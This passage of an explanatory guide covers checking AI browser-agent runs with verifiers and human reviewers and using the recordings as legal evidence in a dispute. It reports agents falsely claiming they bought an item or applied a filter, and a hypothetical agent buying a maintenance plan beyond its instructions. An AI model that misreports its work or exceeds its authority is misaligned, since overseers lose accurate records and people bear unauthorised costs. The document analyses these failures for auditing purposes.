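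At ten minutes a run, the office needs eight reviewers instead of 21. About a quarter of the runs they see are failures, compared with a tenth of all runs, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

The reviewers will also miss some of the 92 failures. If they recognise 26 out of 48, as in the last study of Magentic-UI, they will catch about 50 and miss about 42. With the eight that the verifier missed, about 50 failures get through. If the reviewers checked all 1,000 runs at the same hit rate, they would miss about 46, so using the verifier cuts their work by more than 60 percent but lets through about four more failures. Reviewers may do better than this if the verifier's reasons lead them to the right screenshot.

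The result depends heavily on which error rates apply:

| Source of the error rates | False passes | False alarms | Runs for a person | Failures the verifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase runs | 8% | 31% | 371 | 8 |
| The same, judged by people's first verdicts | 5% | 62% | 653 | 5 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2, Browserbase runs | 26% | 29% | 335 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 with tools, AgentHorizon's hardest cases | 10% | 28.2% | 344 | 10 |

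If the annotators' first verdicts were right, the office has to review almost twice as many runs as the later verdicts suggest. The office can measure its own rates by having people judge a few hundred runs without seeing the verifier's verdicts, then checking any disagreements against the shop's order pages.

The random sample should include runs that the verifier passed. If reviewers check 60 of these passed runs a day, they will see, on average, about four failures that the verifier missed every five days.

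### Failures that both the model and the reviewer miss

A verifier that reads only screenshots and logs has the same gaps in its evidence as a person reading them. A person can leave the verdict open, but the Universal Verifier must label the outcome a success or a failure. Under its rules, the outcome is a failure if the agent did not view everything it needed to, which may explain some of the verifier's false alarms.

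Both also tend to trust the agent's account. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent that had to buy a box of cereal stopped after putting it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent tried and failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. The participant who believed Magentic-UI's log about the garlic puffs made a similar mistake.

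*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in newer models. It tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled runs, and they marked failed runs as successful far more often than they marked successful runs as failed. The models also relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. The Universal Verifier more often rejects successful runs than passes failed ones, perhaps partly because it gives screenshots priority over the agent's account.

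Runs that are difficult for people to judge are often difficult for models too. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and most of the 284 hard cases came from runs on which they disagreed. On these cases, the best model was right less than 70 percent of the time, and the models averaged 52 percent. A verifier is therefore a poor tiebreaker when two reviewers disagree.

Human labels can also be too lenient. One of Microsoft's experts re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item with a picture of a desktop screen but chose one that showed a phone screen. A model trained to agree with such labels could learn the same mistakes.

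The Universal Verifier has some advantages over a person. It scores each screenshot in a separate call, so it treats the 47th the same as the first and doesn't have to keep one in memory while examining the next. It should be less prone to the lapses that come from long hours of watching, and more useful for catching a changed digit than for catching an event the recorder missed.

The verifier and a reviewer share some weaknesses, so an office can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how many failures both will miss. If the verifier misses 8 percent of failures, the reviewer misses 46 percent, and their errors are unrelated, both would miss only about 4 percent when each checks every run. But if five of every 100 failures leave no trace in the screenshots or the log, more readers of the same record will not find them.

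## Using a recording to settle a dispute

A reviewer who can't tell whether a run succeeded can leave the verdict open and check the shop's order page. In a dispute, the office has to convince someone else, such as a bank or a judge, while the other side looks for weaknesses in the recording.

Suppose the office's card statement shows that, on the day of the door-seal order, the shop also charged 149 euros for a two-year maintenance plan. The shop had offered the plan on the confirmation page, beside a "Buy" button. The office believes the agent bought it without permission and asks the agent's vendor for the money. The vendor, which also hosted the browser, has a video that shows the pointer clicking "Buy" at 14:03:10.

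The video is authentic if it is the unaltered record of that session, and complete if nothing relevant is missing. Its weight is how strongly it supports the office's claim. A ten-second clip can be authentic but incomplete if it leaves out the employee's approval a minute earlier. A complete recording may still carry little weight as evidence of who clicked.

### From a click on "Buy" to an unauthorised purchase

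The office's conclusion depends on seven premises:

| Premise | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The video shows this run, unaltered | Run number in the log; a hash taken at the time | It comes from another run, or someone edited it |
| The click came just before the shop recorded the sale | Both clocks, compared | The sale happened earlier or much later |
| The click reached the button | The execution result in the action log | The player drew a click that never took place |
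| The agent sent the click | A log of who had control | The employee had taken over |
| The browser was signed in to the office's account | Account name; login history | Someone else's account was still open |
| The click caused the charge | The shop's request log and order number | The request failed, and a colleague bought the plan separately |
| Nobody had authorised the purchase | The instruction, approvals and settings | The employee agreed to it in the chat |

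The clocks on the browser's machine and the shop's server may differ, so they need checking. The door-seal order can serve as a reference. If the agent's log puts the click on "Place order" at 14:01:30 and the shop recorded that order at 14:02:20, the shop's clock is about 50 seconds ahead. The click on "Buy" therefore happened at about 14:04:00 by the shop's clock. A sale recorded at 14:04:02 fits. A sale recorded at 14:03:12 would have come 48 seconds before the click, even though it looks like a better match for the video. The shop may also record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind most of western Europe in summer.

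The video can't show whether the agent or the employee was controlling the mouse. If the log shows that the employee had control from 13:58 to 14:00, and the action log contains a click at the button's coordinates at 14:03:10, the agent probably sent it. Without a record of when control changed, the vendor can plausibly blame the employee.

The shop's server has the best evidence of the sale. Its log may show one request from the agent's browser and a reply with an order number, or it may show that the request failed and the sale came from a colleague's phone. The office can see its own order history but usually has to ask the shop for the log.

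Authorisation depends on what the employee wrote and approved. The instruction to buy one door seal for no more than 40 euros doesn't cover a maintenance plan, but a later reply of "yes, add the cover" might. The office may owe the shop the money even if the agent exceeded its instructions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The office's claim against the vendor is separate and depends largely on their contract.

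A few small doubts can add up. If each of the seven premises is 95 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

If the seven premises each have a 5 percent chance of being false and are not independent, the chance that all of them are true is still at least 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65. That would usually be enough in a civil case, where the claim only has to be more likely than not, but far too little for a criminal conviction. The conclusion also can't be more probable than its weakest premise, so if there is only a 40 percent chance that the agent had control, better proof that the file is genuine can't raise the claim above 40 percent.

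### What hashes, timestamps and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a video of any length. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If a video's hash in court matches the one calculated a year earlier, the file has not changed.

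A different hash doesn't prove tampering, since converting a video to another format changes its hash even if every frame looks the same. A matching hash doesn't help much if the vendor kept both the file and the only copy of the hash, because the vendor could have replaced both.

For a log, software can link the hashes. It calculates each one from the previous hash and the new entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

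Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone deletes entry 23 from a log of 40, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. But whoever controls the whole log can delete the entry and recalculate the later hashes. Someone could also cut off the last five entries and leave a valid chain of 35. Sending the final hash and the number of entries to an outsider when the run ends guards against both.

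To get a trusted timestamp, the office sends a file's hash to an independent service, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the video. The timestamp proves that the file existed by then, but not when anyone recorded it. If the run ended at 14:05 and the vendor obtained the timestamp at 17:00, someone could have edited the video in between. To show that a recording isn't older than claimed, the recorder can also save an unpredictable number from an outside service when the run starts. In the EU, the law presumes that a timestamp from an officially qualified service gives the accurate time and that the data are intact.

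With signed capture, the recorder signs each piece of video with a secret key as soon as the piece is recorded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing immediately shortens the time in which someone could edit the video unnoticed, especially if a security chip holds the key. But the signature only shows which key was used, and the vendor may control both the key and the recorder. A recorder can also sign an accurate recording of a page that displays a false order number.

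The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching such information to media files. A C2PA manifest contains statements about how someone made and edited the file, a hash that ties those statements to the file's content, and a signature. For an edited recording such as Warp's, the manifest could list the cuts. Software can check that the statements belong to the file and that nobody has changed them since signing, but not that they are true. Many programs also strip this data when they save or upload a file, so a missing manifest is not a sign of forgery.

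| Support | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Whether the first was genuine |
| Hash-chained log, final hash held elsewhere | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the saved entries since | Events that the software never logged |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | What happened to it before then |
| Signed capture | The holder of a particular key signed this data | Whether the key's holder was honest and the screen was accurate |
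| C2PA manifest | The signer attached these statements to this file | Whether the statements are true or mention every edit |

### Finding out whether anything is missing

A valid signature on a two-minute clip doesn't verify anything about the other 20 minutes. To check whether anything is missing, the office needs a count that doesn't come from the clip. If the action log has 41 numbered actions and the recorder was set to save one screenshot after each, there should be 41 screenshots. If screenshots 23 to 25 are missing, the log shows what the agent was doing then. A pause or failed upload recorded in the log may explain the gap.

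Evidence can also disappear, or seem to, by accident. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, a software bug in the courts service of England and Wales caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost. If a file seems to be missing, the vendor should therefore search the underlying storage as well as the replay page.

In US federal courts, if one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side require any other part that in fairness should be considered with it. Since December 2023, this has applied even if the added part would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. If the vendor showed the click on "Buy", the office could ask the court to include the preceding chat with the employee. The rule covers statements, so the office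 might have to argue that silent footage of a screen counts as one. The rule also doesn't help if the missing footage no longer exists.

### Getting a recording into evidence in the United States

To meet the first requirement, authentication, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence under Rule 901(a) for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that side claims. An employee who watched the run could testify that the video shows it, or an engineer could describe the recording system and show that it produces an accurate result, under Rule 901(b)(9). The jury can still decide that the recording proves little.

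Under two rules in force since December 2017, the engineer may not have to appear in court. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produced the record accurately. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy matches the original, which usually means that their hashes match. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. Under the official note to that rule, the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

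Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability by requiring an accurate result. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that has considered this criticism. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports a warning in the committee's staff memo that abolishing the rule could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

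In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), an appeals court ruled that prosecutors should not have been allowed to use a printout of a social media profile as evidence. The profile had the defendant's name, photo and personal details, but nothing showed that he had created or controlled it. Similarly, a screenshot with an employee's name in the corner does not by itself show that the employee was using the account.

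*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerned a Google Earth image with a marker at the place of an arrest. The court held that a marker placed automatically from coordinates was not hearsay, because a program made the assertion and the hearsay rules apply only to assertions by people. The analysis would have been different if a person had placed and labelled the marker. The court treated concerns about faulty software as a matter for the rules on authentication. A party offering a replay should be ready to explain which labels and click marks the software added and which a person added.

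A general suspicion of forgery is a weak challenge to a recording. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. By contrast, the hospital sued in *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* found a specific fault in an image of harassing text messages, which the plaintiff said came from her old iPhone. Its expert noticed that one emoji was drawn in a style the phone's software could not display, and in 2021 the judge dismissed her case because she had fabricated evidence. A similar clue in a browser recording would be a page design that the shop introduced after the alleged date.

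### Proposed Rule 707 and the draft rule on deepfakes

The federal committee has spent three years considering whether artificial intelligence needs its own rules. Its proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, would have applied Rule 702's reliability test for experts to "machine-generated" evidence. It would have covered a machine's output offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

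Many objections concerned the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared the rule could cover surveillance footage and geolocation data. Others thought the rule was too narrow because it would do nothing about fakes whose makers deny using AI.

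In May 2026, the committee declined to move the rule forward. It preferred a redraft that would cover only artificial intelligence and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. The accompanying note suggests asking which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether the opposing party has access to the system. The redraft would probably not apply to an ordinary screen recording, because the recording contains no opinion. However, it could well apply to a verifier's verdict that the agent made an unauthorised purchase, if a party offered the verdict without an expert.

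The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, which are AI-made forgeries. Someone who calls a video a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets.

Neither draft is law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate AI output from ordinary software and that the committee appears split over deepfakes, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI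 Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

### Horizon and the English presumption

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the machine had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repealing that section in 1997. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Ministry of Justice, 2025) explains that a defendant now has to show that the software may have been faulty before the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

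The Post Office cases exposed the danger of relying on a system's records as evidence. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and prosecutors treated them as evidence that the subpostmasters running the branches had taken money. Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

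Subpostmasters who suspected a fault could see their own screens but not the data and error records behind them. In December 2019, the judge in a civil case brought by a group of them found that bugs could have caused apparent shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A record under a subpostmaster's name was therefore weak evidence that the subpostmaster had made it. The barrister Marshall notes in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice* that this was the first time the Post Office had to prove that Horizon was reliable, and it failed. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

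PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that the side relying on software should have to prove its reliability. Even an expert may find an algorithm hard to explain, and a defendant usually has less information than the prosecution. The case against a stricter rule is that computer records now appear in many prosecutions, including high-volume ones for driving offences, and proving that every phone and server worked would take time and money.

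The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025. It suggested covering records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as photographs, text messages and video footage. A recording of an agent's screen doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the recorder captures the picture but the shop's software produces the total shown in it. A DOM replay is closer to a software-generated record, because software also rebuilds the picture.

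Reform has been slow. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a duty on prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). By 10 March, peers were discussing changes to the rules of court procedure, and one complained that these would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, 2026). UK Parliament (2026) lists the bill as an Act, with a text dated 8 May. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion". Anyone facing such evidence should check the current Act and procedure rules.

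A dispute over a maintenance plan would normally be a civil case. In the civil courts of England and Wales, a party that receives a document from the other side is treated as accepting that the document is authentic unless the party gives notice that it wants proof. Videos count as documents, so an office that doubts the vendor's recording has to give this notice in time.

### When the vendor holds the recording

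The vendor in the maintenance-plan dispute holds the video and may have to pay if the video shows the agent was at fault. It knows what problems its recorder had that week, and it can choose which clip to send. It may also let the rest expire under its normal retention period. The vendor won't necessarily cheat, but the office shouldn't rely on it alone to select and interpret the evidence.

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer fault can make a case without proper access to the system. An office can partly address this problem in advance with a contract that gives it the original files and logs on request, requires the vendor to suspend deletion after a complaint, and provides for an independent expert if the two disagree. The contract can also specify what a recording has to show before either side pays, as Upwork's rules do for hourly work. Sending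 each run's final log hash to the office automatically would cost very little.

The office's own records can matter more than the vendor's. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a chatbot's advice about applying for a bereavement fare and kept a screenshot of it. The Canadian tribunal used the screenshot in finding the airline responsible for the advice. The chatbot answered questions and didn't operate a browser, but the customer was in a stronger position because he didn't need the airline's copy.

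### Slow motion and perceived intent

People who agree on what a video shows may still disagree about whether someone acted deliberately, and playback speed affects that judgment. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people real surveillance footage of a killing or broadcast replays of violent tackles in American football, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion judged the action more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. This happened even when they knew how much time had really passed.

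In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) later found something similar in a study with a different design. The 88 elite football referees in that study recognised fouls about equally well at either speed, but gave harsher punishments after watching in slow motion.

The bias matters most for the people in a recording, because software has no intent of the kind these viewers were judging. Suppose the vendor argues that the employee approved the maintenance plan, and the video shows an approval box for 1.2 seconds before the employee clicked "Continue". At quarter speed the box stays up for 4.8 seconds, which looks like enough time to read it. Whoever decides the dispute should first watch the moment at normal speed, with a clock on the screen, and use slow motion only to establish details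 such as which button the pointer was on. A video edited to remove waiting time also needs the clock, because the cuts can make a careful decision look hasty.

### What to preserve on the first day

Some evidence, such as Copilot Studio's detailed logs, can disappear within days. US federal courts can also penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The office should therefore start with whatever is likely to vanish first:

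1. Suspend automatic deletion for the run, and ask the vendor in writing to do the same. Give the run number, the time with its time zone, and the kinds of record to keep.
2. Stop the agent from using the same account or machine. If the machine is virtual, save a copy of its disk before anyone resets it.
3. Save the shop's order page, account history, login history and emails before cancelling anything. Ask the shop to keep its server logs.
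4. Export the original recording, including unedited video, separate frames and page events. A film of the replay player is only a backup.
5. Export the complete action log, with the model's requests, execution results, network records, and the times at which people approved actions or took control.
6. Save the instruction, the full conversation, the agent's permissions, the versions of the model and software, and the recorder's settings for masking and frame rate.
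7. Compare the clocks of the agent's machine and the shop with a reliable time source, and write down the differences.
8. Ask everyone who used the account or computer that day to write down what they did, before they watch the recording.
9. Calculate a hash for every file, get a trusted timestamp for the list of hashes, and store the originals where nobody can change them. Work on copies, and log who opens the originals.
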